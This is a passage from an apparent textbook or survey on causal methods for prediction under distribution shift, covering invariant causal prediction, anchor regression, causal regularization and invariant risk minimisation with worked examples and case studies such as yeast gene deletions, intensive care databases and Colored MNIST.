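When the features are continuous, even a flexible test of invariance cannot both control its error rate and have useful power without some assumption about how the target depends on the features. Heinze-Deml and colleagues therefore compared six types of test in simulations. The most dependable test fits a flexible regression to the pooled data and then compares the residuals' distributions across environments. It assumes that the spread of the noise does not depend on the features.

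All six types kept the rate of false findings near or below the intended 5 per cent, but their power was often low. The measure of success was the number of features in both the output and the set of true causes, divided by the number in either. The average reached about a third for a target with one cause and about a tenth for a target with three. Heinze-Deml and colleagues advise using the linear version when there are strong reasons to believe the relationship is linear, because they expect it to have more power. A builder who tries the linear version first and then a nonlinear one should halve α to allow for the second attempt.

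### Tests for binary targets

Many predictors have a yes-or-no target, such as whether a patient survives or whether a post is hateful. Such a target cannot simply be modelled as a function of the features plus noise, so the tests above do not carry over directly. *Model-based causal feature selection for general response types* (Kook, Saengkyongam and colleagues, 2023) develops tests for binary, ordered and count data and for survival times, including those of patients still alive when the study ended.

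They illustrate the method with a binary target Y, one cause X1 and one effect X2, in two environments that differ in the distributions of both features. For each subset of features, the test does the following:

1. It fits a logistic regression for Y and subtracts the predicted probability from the actual value, 0 or 1.
2. It predicts the environment, also coded 0 or 1, from the same features with a flexible method such as a random forest, and again subtracts the prediction from the actual value.
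3. It checks whether the two sets of residuals are correlated.

If the subset is invariant, knowing the environment doesn't help predict Y, so the correlation should be zero. In a sample of 500 cases, {X1} was the only non-empty subset that passed, although the model with both features predicted Y more accurately.

The second step makes the test much less sensitive to errors in the logistic regression, which will usually be slightly wrong for some values of the features. Without this step, one would correlate the residuals of Y with the environment label itself. If the values where the regression is wrong are more common in one environment, the error would then produce a correlation even when the subset is invariant. After the second step, what remains of the environment label is nearly uncorrelated with any function of the features, including this error.

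Kook and colleagues also tried adding the environment to the regression and testing whether its coefficients are zero. This test had high power in simulations, but it rejected invariant sets too often when the model was slightly wrong, such as by omitting a curved effect.

### Too many features

With p features there are 2ᵖ subsets, which is 8,192 for 13 features and more than a billion for 30. Peters and colleagues test the empty set first, then single features, then pairs. The search can stop as soon as the kept subsets have no feature in common, because the output must then be empty. This happens immediately if the empty set passes. A non-empty answer usually requires the full search.

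One way to shorten the search over subsets is to assume that the target has at most a few direct causes and test only subsets up to that size. Another is to first discard features with little predictive value, using a regression on the pooled data. Two common choices are the lasso, which sets many coefficients to zero, and boosting, which builds a predictor gradually from the most useful features. If this screening keeps all the direct causes with probability at least 1 − α, the final guarantee weakens only to 1 − 2α.

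Martinet, Strzalkowski and Engelhardt (2022), in *Variance Minimization in the Wasserstein Space for Invariant Causal Prediction*, warn that screening may discard direct causes while keeping features that are not causes. A discarded cause then acts like an unmeasured variable, and there may be no invariant subset of the remaining features. Because effects of the target often predict it well, a strict limit on the number of features can favour them over weak causes.

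### Gene deletions in yeast

Deleting a gene shows which other genes it influences, so Peters and colleagues could check ICP's results against experiments. They used the yeast data mentioned earlier, with unmodified cells as one environment and cells with a deleted gene as the other. The data record the activity of 6,170 genes, and they took each gene in turn as the target.

To keep the check fair, they divided the deletions into three groups. When testing whether a gene was a cause, they left out the group that contained its deletion. They used boosting to reduce the candidate causes for each target to ten and tested only subsets of up to three genes, which left 176 subsets per target. They also ignored a target unless at least one subset fitted well, with a p-value above 0.1.

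ICP produced eight findings that could be checked, at a significance level of 0.01 after correction for the number of targets. (Bühlmann's later summary gives the level as 0.05.) Peters and colleagues counted a finding as confirmed if deleting the supposed cause moved the target gene's activity into the highest or lowest 1 per cent of the range in unmodified cells. Six of the eight met this test. Only 9.2 per cent of all gene pairs meet it, so random guessing would very rarely get even four out of eight. Each competing method had one or two confirmed effects among its eight strongest findings.

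These results support the claim that the method can find real effects, though the confirmation does not distinguish direct effects from indirect ones. They support the guarantee less strongly, because under it even one false finding should have been unlikely. The two unconfirmed findings could be due to hidden variables, side effects of deleting a gene or the rough criterion for confirmation. When Peters and colleagues relaxed the requirement of a good fit by lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.01, the number of findings rose to 21, but only nine were confirmed. The original eight findings are also a very small share of the causal links that must exist among the 6,170 genes.

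### College degrees in the United States

In the same paper, Peters and colleagues applied ICP to a binary target, whether a pupil later obtained at least a bachelor's degree. The data cover 4,739 pupils from about 1,100 US high schools, with features such as test scores, family income, ethnicity and parents' education. They formed two environments by splitting the pupils at the median distance to the nearest four-year college, which was 10 miles. They used logistic regression and the fast test on pooled residuals.

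Of the 8,192 subsets, 1,565 passed. The empty set failed because pupils who lived near a college were more likely to obtain a degree. ICP found two causes: a high test score made a degree more likely, and having a father without a degree made it less likely. Both features must have been in every passing subset, and only 2,048 subsets contain both. The test therefore rejected only about a quarter of those, so it gave little information about the other features.

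The economists Debopam Bhattacharya and Oliver Linton questioned the split. Labour economists often use distance to college in studies of earnings because they expect it to affect whether people attend. If a nearby college makes a degree more likely in ways that the other features do not capture, the environment acts directly on the target. Parents who value education may also choose to live near a college. Both problems can occur even though distance precedes the degree, and either could make every subset fail, given enough data and a sensitive test. Many subsets passed, but this is not strong evidence against these problems, because the version of the test suggested for logistic regression compares only the average residuals of the two groups.

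Other discussants asked what anyone had learned from the study. Peng Ding and Avi Feller expected all the features to be causes of graduation, and Tyler VanderWeele found the effect of test scores hardly surprising. They thought the method was better suited to studying genes, because most pairs of genes have no direct link. For prediction, the useful result would be a feature that looks informative but fails the test, and the study did not report one.

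### How to read an empty answer

ICP can return nothing for several reasons, and the p-values of the individual subsets help to tell them apart.

| Result of the tests | Likely reasons | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The empty set passes | The environments hardly change the causes, or there are too few cases | More varied environments or more data |
| Several subsets pass but share no feature | Correlated features can replace one another, or there are too few cases | Look for a small group that overlaps every passing subset |
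| Every subset fails | The environment acts on the target, a cause is missing, or the test assumes the wrong form | Remove suspect environments, measure more variables or use a more flexible test |

Software needs an explicit rule for the last row. Niels Richard Hansen pointed out in the discussion that the intersection of no sets contains everything by mathematical convention, so a program that followed this convention would return every feature as a cause. Peters and colleagues define the output as empty instead.

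Heinze-Deml and colleagues give an example with correlated features. Their target is a country's fertility rate, the environments are six continents, and the nine features include infant mortality, under-five mortality, and income per head. Three subsets passed at the 0.1 level. One contained only under-five mortality, and the other two contained infant mortality along with economic or social features. No feature was in all three subsets, so ICP returned no features, but each subset contained at least one of the two mortality rates. By the same argument as before, at least one of these rates is a direct cause with probability at least 90 per cent if the assumptions hold, though we cannot tell which from the data.

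The passing subsets can also produce predictions. Heinze-Deml and colleagues left out one continent at a time and predicted how much fertility had changed in each of its countries between 1973 and 2008. For each country, they combined the intervals from all the passing subsets into one. These combined intervals were designed to contain the true change at least 80 per cent of the time, and did so in 88 per cent of cases. Intervals from a random forest, a standard machine learning method, using all nine features contained it in 61 per cent. This comparison favours ICP as a guide to uncertainty, but it does not show that ICP's predictions were more accurate, because wider intervals contain the true value more often.

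Qingyuan Zhao, Charles Zheng, Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani applied linear ICP to measurements of 11 signalling proteins (last row of the table). For nine, every subset failed the invariance test. For the other two, ICP returned three causes in total, only one of which was already known. Peters and colleagues replied that some of the experiments may have acted directly on the target protein. They recommended running ICP on each pair of environments and combining the results, with a correction for the number of pairs. A pair in which an experiment acted on the target will usually contribute nothing, but the other pairs can still reveal causes.

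A single bad environment can thus make the output empty, and so can a very large sample. Real relationships are seldom exactly the same across environments, and with enough data a test will reject invariance because of differences too small to matter for prediction. In Heinze-Deml and colleagues' simulations, raising the sample size from 2,000 to 5,000 reduced power for one target because small errors in the fitted curves became statistically significant. Hansen asked for a method that could find approximately invariant models. Anchor regression, the subject of the next section, provides one.

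### What hidden confounders do

A hidden confounder can make every subset of features fail the invariance test, or lead ICP to return an indirect cause in place of a direct one. Suppose the prescribed dose of a drug affects its concentration in the blood, which affects the severity of poisoning. Poor kidney function, which nobody has measured, raises the concentration and also makes the poisoning worse. Hospitals differ only in the doses they prescribe.

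The concentration is the only direct cause among the features, but it is not an invariant set. Where doses are high, a patient with a given concentration probably has better kidney function than one with the same concentration elsewhere, and so is less ill. The prescribed dose alone is an invariant set because it is unrelated to kidney function, and the dose and concentration together are also invariant. ICP therefore returns the dose, which is an indirect cause. Peters and colleagues prove more generally that, if no two effects cancel exactly, the output contains only direct or indirect causes of the target with probability at least 1 − α, even with hidden confounders.

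If the prescribed dose is also missing from the data, no subset passes. The concentration fails for the reason given above, and the empty set fails because severity differs between hospitals. ICP then returns nothing, even though the concentration would be useful for prediction.

Peters and colleagues also propose a test that allows hidden confounders whose distribution is the same in every environment. It looks for weights such that the target minus the weighted sum of the features has the same distribution everywhere, without requiring that difference to be independent of the features. Ordinary regression cannot find these weights, and a brute-force search takes exponentially longer as features are added.

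### Faster estimators

Later methods try to avoid testing every subset. One approach starts from the fact that, if any subset passes, ICP returns a feature exactly when every subset without it fails. Kook and colleagues use this to give each feature a p-value, the largest among the subsets that omit it, but this still requires testing every subset. Martinet and colleagues instead run one test per feature, looking for any function of the other features whose residuals have the same distribution in every environment. If no such function exists, the feature is a cause.

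In the poisoning example, leaving out the dose means predicting severity by cX2 for some number c. When the dose variance is 1 in A and 4 in B, the residual variance in B exceeds that in A by

3(1 − c)² + 0.75c².

This is positive for every c, so no choice of c makes the hospitals agree, and the dose must be a cause. The hospitals can still agree when the reading is left out, because Y − X1 has the same distribution in both. With real data, Martinet and colleagues measure disagreement by the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Their method needs 13 tests for 13 features instead of 8,192. It does not check whether the residuals are independent of the features, so even with unlimited data it can miss causes that ICP would find.

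In *Bayesian Hierarchical Invariant Prediction*, Madaleno, Sand and colleagues (2025) fit a single model to all the features. Each feature has a separate coefficient in each environment, and the model treats these coefficients as draws from a common distribution. A feature counts as invariant if its coefficients are clearly different from zero and nearly the same across environments. This method avoids searching over subsets of features and lets the user include prior knowledge, for instance that most features have no effect.

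The drawback is that the hierarchical method evaluates each feature only in combination with all the others. In the poisoning example, the weights on both features differ between the hospitals, so under Madaleno and colleagues' criterion the method would miss the dose, which ICP finds. If the hospitals used the same type of instrument and differed only in their doses, both weights would be constant, and the method would accept both the dose and the reading. ICP would still return only the dose, because the set {X1} passes the invariance test and {X2} does not. The hierarchical method is therefore safer when the builder already knows that none of the features is an effect of the target.

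Other estimators replace the search with continuous optimisation. An adversarial estimator trains a predictor together with a second model, which is trained to predict the predictor's errors in each environment from the same features. Training penalises the predictor whenever the second model can predict those errors. With the pooled predictor, 0.385 X1 + 0.615 X2, the second model would find the pattern −0.185 X1 + 0.185 X2 in the errors from hospital A. It would find no pattern in either hospital if the predictor used only the dose, with a weight of 1.

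One can also minimise a weighted sum of the risks in which some weights are negative. With two environments, if the larger risk gets a weight of 1 + γ and the smaller a weight of −γ, the sum equals the larger risk plus γ times the gap between them. In the poisoning example, the best weight on the reading is then 1/(2 + 0.75γ), which falls from 0.5 when γ is 0 to about 0.11 when γ is 10, and approaches zero as γ grows. Negative weights can make the objective nonconvex, so an optimiser may not find the best solution.

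## Trading stability against accuracy with anchor regression

Invariant causal prediction requires exact invariance, which can fail because of hidden confounders, environments that act on the target, or small differences between environments. Bühlmann sees such violations as the main concern about the method. Exact invariance can also fail when the coefficients of a relationship are stable but the noise changes. Even where an invariant set of predictors exists, relying on it can waste information. If a model builder knows that instruments in new hospitals will be only a little worse than those already seen, ignoring their readings sacrifices accuracy for unnecessary protection.

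Dominik Rothenhäusler, Nicolai Meinshausen, Bühlmann and Jonas Peters introduced anchor regression in 2018. It replaces the pass-or-fail test with an adjustable penalty. The builder sets one number, γ, according to how large a shift the predictor must withstand.

### The objective

An anchor variable is an observed variable, such as an environment label, that influences the system but is not influenced by it. It may act on the features, the hidden confounders and even the target, which Bühlmann's two conditions on environments rule out. In the basic version, all effects are linear and all variables have mean zero.

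Let r = Y − Xb be the residual of a linear predictor with weights b, and let P_A r be the best linear prediction of r from the anchors. Anchor regression chooses b to minimise

**E[(r − P_A r)²] + γ E[(P_A r)²].**

If the anchor is an environment label, P_A r is the mean residual in each environment. The first term is then the average variance of the residuals within environments, and the second is γ times the average squared mean residual. A mean residual far from zero means that predictions are systematically too high or too low in that environment.

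Some values of γ give familiar methods:

- **γ = 1** gives pooled least squares, because the two terms add up to E[r²].
- **γ = 0** ignores differences in the mean residual. The weights are the same as in a regression that includes the anchors as extra features.
- **γ → ∞** gives the most accurate predictor among those whose residuals are uncorrelated with the anchors. If the anchors affect the target only through the features, and there are enough of them, this is the economists' method of two-stage least squares. It recovers the causal coefficients despite hidden confounders.

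In the published discussion of Bühlmann's article, Vanessa Didelez warned that γ = 0 can amplify the bias from a hidden confounder, as Bühlmann (2020) reports in *Rejoinder*. The bias can be calculated in a model from Londschien (2026), *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, where X := A + H + noise and Y := βX + H + noise, H is hidden, and every term has variance 1. Anchor regression then estimates β + 1/(2 + γ), which is too high by 1/3 with pooled least squares (γ = 1) and by 1/2 with γ = 0. Adjusting for A removes variation in X that is unrelated to H, so H accounts for a larger share of what is left. Adding the environment label as an ordinary feature can therefore move a predictor's other weights further from their causal values.

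Anchor regression needs only standard software. When the anchor is an environment label, one takes each variable, including the target, and adds (√γ − 1) times its mean within an environment to every value from that environment, then runs ordinary least squares. This multiplies the distances between environment means by √γ and leaves differences within environments unchanged. For other anchors, one multiplies the data by I − (1 − √γ)Π, where Π is the projection matrix onto the anchors. With many features, one can replace least squares with the lasso.

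### An instrument with an offset

In the earlier poisoning example, instruments differed in how noisy they were. Suppose instead that they are equally noisy but badly calibrated, so that one hospital's instrument reads 1 too high and the other's reads 1 too low. With equal numbers of patients in each hospital,

Y := X1 + ε,
X2 := Y + A + η,

where A is +1 or −1, and X1, ε and η have variance 1. As before, the best weight on the dose X1 is one minus the weight b on the reading X2. The residual is then (1 − b)ε − bη − bA. Its mean is −b in one hospital and b in the other, so the objective is

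(1 − b)² + b² + γb²,

which is smallest at **b = 1/(2 + γ)**. If the squared offset in new hospitals averages v, the mean squared error there is (1 − b)² + b²(1 + v).

| Predictor | Weight on reading | v = 1 (as in training) | v = 7 | v = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares (γ = 1) | 1/3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 11.67 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 7) | 1/9 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 2.04 |
| Causal predictor (γ → ∞) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

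Choosing γ = 7 raises the error in hospitals like the training ones by about 22 per cent, but gives the lowest error that any weights can achieve when v is 7. The predictor is better than the dose alone as long as v is below 2γ + 2, which is 16 here and 4 for least squares. It is therefore still better to use the reading than to discard it if the builder underestimates the shift by half. If v reaches 100, the dose alone has lower error.

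### The worst-case theorem

The example illustrates a general result. Suppose the anchors' contribution to the system changes in size but keeps to the directions in which it already varied. Formally, a vector δ replaces A, where δ is uncorrelated with the noise and E[δδᵀ] is at most γE[AAᵀ]. Then for every choice of weights b, the largest possible mean squared error over all such shifts equals the penalised risk:

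**max E[r²] = E[(r − P_A r)²] + γ E[(P_A r)²].**

The proof uses the fact that, in a linear system, the residual is the sum of a noise term and a term linear in the anchors. The two are uncorrelated, so their mean squares add. The shift doesn't change the noise term, and it multiplies the mean square of the anchor term by at most γ, with equality when δ = √γA. The right-hand side depends only on the training distribution, so a builder can estimate the worst-case risk without data from the shifted environments.

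Bühlmann checked this in simulations with ten features, a hidden confounder and anchors that acted on the target. When he multiplied the anchors by √10 in the test data, anchor regression with γ = 7 had substantially lower errors than least squares. Without the extra shift, it did slightly worse than least squares.

Didelez pointed out that the type of intervention matters. A shift moves a variable but leaves its links to its causes intact, whereas other interventions cut those links, as when an instrument breaks and always shows 0. In that case, the predictor in the example with γ = 7 would have an error of 1.01, even though 0 is an ordinary reading. This is above the 0.89 that the theorem guarantees for shifts of up to seven times the training variance. Bühlmann agreed in his reply that one has to ask which kind of intervention approximates the application. Invariant causal prediction covers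 many more kinds but assumes that the environment does not act on the target.

### Diluted causality

When the environment does act on the target, the most stable predictor may not use the causes at all. Suppose both hospitals have well-calibrated instruments, but patients reach one of them later and are sicker at every dose:

Y := X1 + A + ε,
X2 := Y + η.

The dose alone now has an error of 1 + v, which grows with the difference in delays. No set of features is invariant, so with enough data invariant causal prediction returns nothing. Anchor regression gives the reading a weight of (1 + γ)/(2 + γ). As γ grows, this weight approaches 1 and the weight on the dose approaches 0, because only the reading reflects the extra severity. In the limit, the residual is −η, whose variance is 1 however late the patients arrive.

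Bühlmann proves that, in a linear system, a residual uncorrelated with the anchors has the same distribution under every shift, however strong, in the directions the anchors act on. He calls the features that keep a non-zero weight as γ → ∞ "diluted causal", and considers them more meaningful than those chosen by ordinary regression because they explain the target in a stable way. These features need not cause the target. In the delay example, the only diluted causal feature is an effect of the target, so changing the reading would not help any patient. Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, report a similar outcome for a related method. In their simulation, where one environment shifts the target directly, the stable weights are about 0.44 and −0.92, while the causal weights are 1 and 0.

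The other discussant, the statistician Stefan Wager, was interested in whether findings carry over to new populations. In his example, the average effect of GAIN, a Californian welfare-to-work programme, differed between counties, but its effect on people with given characteristics appeared stable. Bühlmann answered that diluted causal coefficients should replicate in a new population if it differs from the old one only by shifts of the kind above. He also sketched a version of anchor regression for treatment effects, with separate functions of the characteristics for treated and untreated people. It would not require randomised treatment, but would recover the true effect only if the anchors influenced nothing except the features.

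### Choosing γ

In his rejoinder, Bühlmann admits that he has no fully satisfactory way to choose γ and suggests two approaches. If one knows roughly how strong future shifts will be, one can set γ to their average square relative to the training data. Otherwise, one can leave out each environment in turn and pick the γ with the lowest worst-case error across the held-out environments. The second approach assumes that the new environment lies within the range of the old ones.

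His original article also shows that, when the variables are jointly normal, the penalised risk equals a percentile of the expected squared error given the anchor, taken across values of the anchor. γ is the same percentile of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so setting γ = 3.84 minimises the 95th percentile of this error, and γ = 7 minimises the 99.2nd. A builder can therefore choose γ by deciding in what share of environments the predictor may fail, if the training environments are a fair sample of future ones.

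A moderate γ can be sensible even for someone who wants the causal coefficients. Two-stage least squares can have a very large or even infinite variance, and a finite γ reduces it but introduces a bias that is usually small.

### Nonlinear models

Bühlmann extends the method to nonlinear predictors through boosting. At each step, ordinary boosting fits a simple model to the current residuals and adds a fraction of it, typically a tenth, to the predictor. Anchor boosting first adds (γ − 1) times the environment's mean residual to each residual, so the next step puts more weight on correcting predictions that are too high or too low on average in an environment. Any regression method can serve as the simple model.

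He tested this with 300 training cases, two anchors, a hidden confounder and γ fixed at 7. The average square of each anchor rose from 1 in training to about 6 under a moderate shift and about 100 under a strong one. In seven of eight combinations of model, shift and learner, anchor boosting lowered the median error by between 12.5 and 83 per cent compared with the same learner alone. It raised the median error by 101 per cent in the eighth, where the target was partly linear in the features, the shift was strong, and the learner was a random forest, which averages many decision trees.

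A random forest predicts a constant outside the range of its training data, so it cannot follow a linear trend when the features move far outside that range. Bühlmann fixed this by fitting a linear model first and then a random forest to its residuals. Anchor boosting with this combined learner had a median error 83 per cent lower than the combined learner alone, but that baseline was very poor. The table shows the same results relative to a plain random forest.

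| Median error under the strong shift (plain random forest = 100) | Without anchors | Anchor boosting |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100 | 201 |
| Linear model, then random forest | about 510 | 85 |

The gain over a plain forest was 15 per cent. Without anchors, the linear component extrapolated a confounded slope far beyond the training data, which made its predictions much worse. The penalty corrected the slope enough to make extrapolation worthwhile. A forest's inability to extrapolate protects it crudely against such errors, while a model that does extrapolate depends heavily on having the right slope.

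Bühlmann also used anchor boosting to rank features by how much shuffling each feature's values raises the error. In a simulation where only two of ten features entered the equation for the target, this ranking picked out those two much better than a standard random forest.

### Class labels

For yes-or-no targets, *Distributional anchor regression*, a 2022 paper by Kook, Sick and Bühlmann, replaces ordinary residuals with score residuals. A score residual is the rate at which a case's log-likelihood changes as the predictor's score for it increases. In logistic regression, this is the actual value, 0 or 1, minus the predicted probability. The penalty discourages predictors whose average predicted probability in any environment differs from the actual rate of positive cases there.

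Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, combine this idea with boosted trees. They found that the logistic version of the penalised loss is not convex, which makes fitting unstable, so they switched to the probit model, where the probability is the normal distribution function of the score. At a score of 2, or a probability of 97.7 per cent, the residual is 0.06 if the case is positive and −2.37 if it is negative. Confident mistakes therefore dominate an environment's mean residual. They also compute the best value for each leaf of a tree under the full penalised loss. Without that step, their algorithm diverged whenever γ was 50 or more. The worst-case theorem does not extend to these boosted models, so the evidence for them is experimental.

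### Nine intensive care databases

Londschien and colleagues ran the largest such experiment, with 400,000 patients from nine intensive care databases in the United States, Europe and China. They predicted circulatory failure within 8 hours, acute kidney injury within 48 hours, and the future blood levels of lactate and creatinine, which rise when those conditions develop. The anchor was the database a patient came from.

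For a test on one of the six core databases, the training data came from the other five. The remaining three databases were used only for testing, because they differed most: a children's hospital in China, a Chinese hospital whose data cover only patients with suspected infections, and a group of Chicago hospitals with sparser records.

For creatinine, the boosted version with γ above 1 reduced the mean squared error by around 1 per cent in four databases and 3 per cent in the children's hospital. The linear version reduced it by 1 to 3 per cent in three databases, including the children's hospital. For kidney injury, the model's score for picking out rare positive cases improved by about 1 per cent in some databases and 4 per cent in the children's hospital. The other databases often showed no gain.

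To judge whether 1 per cent matters, Londschien and colleagues asked how many local patients a hospital would need to train an equally good model using only its own data. Anchor regression roughly doubled that number in the most favourable cases. These figures assume a good choice of γ, which proved hard to make. Leaving out one database at a time usually selected a γ between 1 and 4, which was reasonable for the core databases but too small for the three unusual ones. Picking the γ with the lowest worst-case error is not a clear solution either, since some databases have high errors simply because their patients are harder to predict. In the linear models, a tenfold increase in ordinary regularisation, which shrinks the coefficients, lowered the best γ about tenfold. Londschien and colleagues know of no explanation for this, and it undermines the idea of setting γ directly from the expected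 size of a shift.

They also tried other anchors, including diagnosis codes. Hospitals usually assign these codes at the end of a stay, so the patient's condition influences them and they are not valid anchors. Performance still improved in some databases. This is encouraging for people who build models and lack valid anchors, but there is no theory for predicting when it will happen again.

The study then asked what to do when the new hospital can supply some labelled patients. The answer depends on how many there are:

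1. **With very few local patients**, it is best to use the external model unchanged.
2. **With more**, it is best to refit the external model. For a linear model, this means penalising distance from the external coefficients. For trees, it means keeping the splits and moving the leaf values towards the local data.
3. **With a large number**, it is best to train on local data alone.

For five of the core databases, the external data were worth roughly 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, and they added nothing once about 10,000 to 50,000 local patients were available. For the children's hospital, the external data were worth only about 100 local patients when predicting lactate or creatinine. In that setting, collecting labels for a few hundred children would help far more than any choice of γ.

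### Shifts in new directions

The worst-case theorem covers only directions in which the training environments already differ, and protecting against shifts in those directions can make the predictor more vulnerable to other shifts. Suppose the hospitals with badly calibrated instruments also have a second instrument, equally noisy but with no offset in either hospital. As γ → ∞, anchor regression moves all weight off the first instrument and gives the dose and the second instrument a weight of one half each. If the second instrument has an offset of 10 in a new hospital, anchor regression's error there is 25.5, compared with 16.4 for least squares, which spreads its weight over all three features.

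*Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (Kostin, Gnecco and Yang, 2025) analyses this problem for linear models in which the environments shift the features. When test shifts lie entirely in new directions, the worst-case error of anchor regression grows at the same rate as that of least squares. The paper derives a predictor that minimises the worst case over all causal coefficients compatible with the training data. This predictor gives no weight to the new directions if shifts in them may be large, but uses some of the information there if the shifts are small. The builder has to state which new directions are possible and how large the shifts and the causal coefficients could be.

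Kostin and colleagues tested the idea on gene activity in single cells, predicting each of 28 genes from the three most correlated with it. The training data included unmodified cells and cells in which one of the three predictor genes had been switched off. The test data also included cells with a different predictor gene switched off. When the test data contained no new type of intervention, anchor regression was among the best methods. As the share of new interventions rose, it and the other existing methods fell further behind the proposed predictor.

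### Rare shifts

Because the penalty averages over environments, it can give too little weight to a large shift that occurs in only a few. Londschien gives an example in which 90 per cent of the data come from environments that shift one feature by 1 in either direction, and 10 per cent from environments that shift another feature by 3. The average squared shift is 0.9 for both features. To cover the rare shift, whose square is 9, γ must be at least 10. A γ that large also protects against shifts in the first feature three times as large as any in the data, which reduces accuracy everywhere.

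His remedy is to average the squared mean residuals over only the worst share α of environments, a quantity known in finance as conditional value at risk (CVaR). Setting α = 0.1 covers the rare shift at γ = 1, and an exact worst-case theorem still holds. The method also avoids giving an environment more weight just because its cases are noisy, as minimising the largest risk directly can do.

Londschien trained models to predict New York taxi fares on about six million trips from July 2019, with the 261 pickup zones as environments. The test data were trips from April 2020, during the pandemic. For linear models, boosted trees and neural networks, lowering both α and γ reduced the error in the worst tenth of zones, while the average error stayed similar. When shifts follow a normal distribution, however, ordinary anchor regression with a larger γ gives the same predictor with less sampling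 error.

He also describes a limit of both versions. The mean residual in a small environment is partly due to chance, so the penalty also applies to noise. If every environment has ten cases, even an infinite γ acts like a γ of about 10. Splitting the data into many tiny environments therefore weakens the protection.

### Shifts that leave the mean residuals alone

In the original poisoning example, the hospitals' instruments differ only in the variance of their noise. Every variable has mean zero in both hospitals, so every linear predictor has a mean residual of zero in both. With the hospital as the anchor, the penalty is therefore zero, and anchor regression returns the pooled predictor, 0.385 X1 + 0.615 X2, for any value of γ.

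Even when the means do differ, two environments supply only one restriction, which is that their mean residuals should be equal. Berarducci and colleagues point out that one restriction cannot determine the weights of two or more features. Their method, causal regularization, also compares variances and covariances. It looks for weights at which a small change in the weights would alter the risk equally in both environments, and penalises distance from them. In this method γ = 0 gives pooled least squares. In the poisoning example, the weight on the reading is

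b = 1/(1.625 + 0.375γ),

which falls from 0.615 at γ = 0 to 0.19 at γ = 10 and approaches zero as γ grows. The method has its own worst-case theorem, for environments whose variances and covariances stay within a bound set by the two training environments. The theorem does not require a linear system or even a causal one.

Berarducci and colleagues tested causal regularization on human retinal cells, predicting the activity of one gene from nine others. They trained on 11,485 unmodified cells and 1,120 cells in which experimenters had intervened on one of four predictor genes, then tested on 417 other interventions. With all the training data, least squares had the lower error for about 75 per cent of the test interventions, mostly by a small margin, while causal regularization had larger gains in a minority. With only 100 cells from each training environment, the share favouring least squares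 fell to about 23 per cent. They attribute the reversal to sampling error, which hurts least squares more in small samples. If so, much of the benefit in the small-sample test came from steadier estimates, which ordinary regularization can also provide.

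## Learning stable features from text and images

The methods described so far start from a table whose columns are meaningful quantities, such as a dose or an instrument reading, and decide which columns to use or how much weight to give them. Text and images have no such columns. As Arjovsky and colleagues point out, causation happens between the things in front of the camera, not between the pixels of the photograph. No set of pixels captures the shape of a cow while leaving out the colour of the grass. Words are only slightly better as features, because a word's meaning depends on the words around it. "Sick", for example, can express disgust, praise or a diagnosis.

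The poisoning example shows why subset tests fail on such data. Suppose the hospitals record only the sum of the dose and the reading, U = X1 + X2, and their difference, V = X1 − X2. As before, the dose has variance 1 in hospital A and 4 in B, and the instrument noise has variance 0.25 in A and 1 in B. None of the four subsets of {U, V} is invariant, so invariant causal prediction returns nothing. Each column mixes the dose with the reading. The two columns together contain the same information as the dose and the reading, and the weights a predictor puts on those two differ between the hospitals. The stable feature is the dose, which no single column contains, so the builder has to construct it as (U + V)/2.

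### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) to construct such features automatically. It learns a representation Φ, which turns a text or image into a vector of numbers, and a classifier w, which turns that vector into a prediction. The same classifier must be the best possible one in every training environment, given the representation:

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,
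subject to: for every e, no other classifier w̄ makes Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) smaller.

Here Rᵉ is the risk in environment e, and w∘Φ applies Φ and then w. With squared error or the logarithmic score, the best classifier predicts the mean of Y given the representation. The constraint therefore requires E[Y | Φ(X) = h] to be the same in all training environments, for every value h that occurs in them. This is weaker than the condition that invariant causal prediction tests, because it lets the noise around the mean differ between environments.

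The problem has two levels. To check a single candidate for Φ, one has to find the best classifier in each environment separately, which is too slow for a neural network. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the constraint with a penalty. The network outputs the prediction f(X) directly, and training minimises

**Σₑ { Rᵉ(f) + λ [d/dw Rᵉ(w·f) at w = 1]² }.**

The derivative measures how multiplying all the predictions by a number slightly above 1 would change the risk. If scaling the predictions up or down would lower the risk in some environment, the predictor is not optimal there and the penalty is positive.

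In the poisoning example, the derivative for the predictor (1 − b)X1 + bX2 is −2b(1 − b(1 + t)), where t is the variance of the instrument noise. For the pooled predictor, with b = 0.615, it is −0.28 in hospital A and 0.28 in B, so scaling the predictions up would reduce the error in A and scaling them down would reduce it in B. The derivatives cancel in the pooled data but not in the penalty, which squares each one before adding them. Among these predictors, only the one with b = 0, which uses the dose alone, has zero penalty in both hospitals.

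The weight λ sets the balance between accuracy in the training environments and stability across them. At λ = 0 the method is pooled training, and a small λ can leave unstable features in use. A very large λ may force the method to choose a predictor that outputs zero for every case, because relationships estimated from limited data never match exactly across environments and every other predictor may incur a penalty. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) write in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that there is no known principled way to choose λ, although the results often depend on it.

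### Colored MNIST

The standard demonstration of IRM uses MNIST, a collection of grey images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues turned it into a problem with one stable and one unstable feature:

1. They gave each image the label 0 if the digit was 0 to 4, and 1 if it was 5 to 9.
2. They reversed 25 per cent of the labels at random.
3. They coloured each image red or green to match its final label, with exceptions. The colour disagreed with the label in 20 per cent of cases in one training environment, 10 per cent in the other, and 90 per cent in the test environment.

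A classifier that recognises every digit and ignores colour is right 75 per cent of the time in every environment. A rule based on colour alone is right in 85 per cent of training cases but only 10 per cent of test cases.

| Accuracy (%) | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Pooled training on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
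| Best possible without colour | 75 | 75 |

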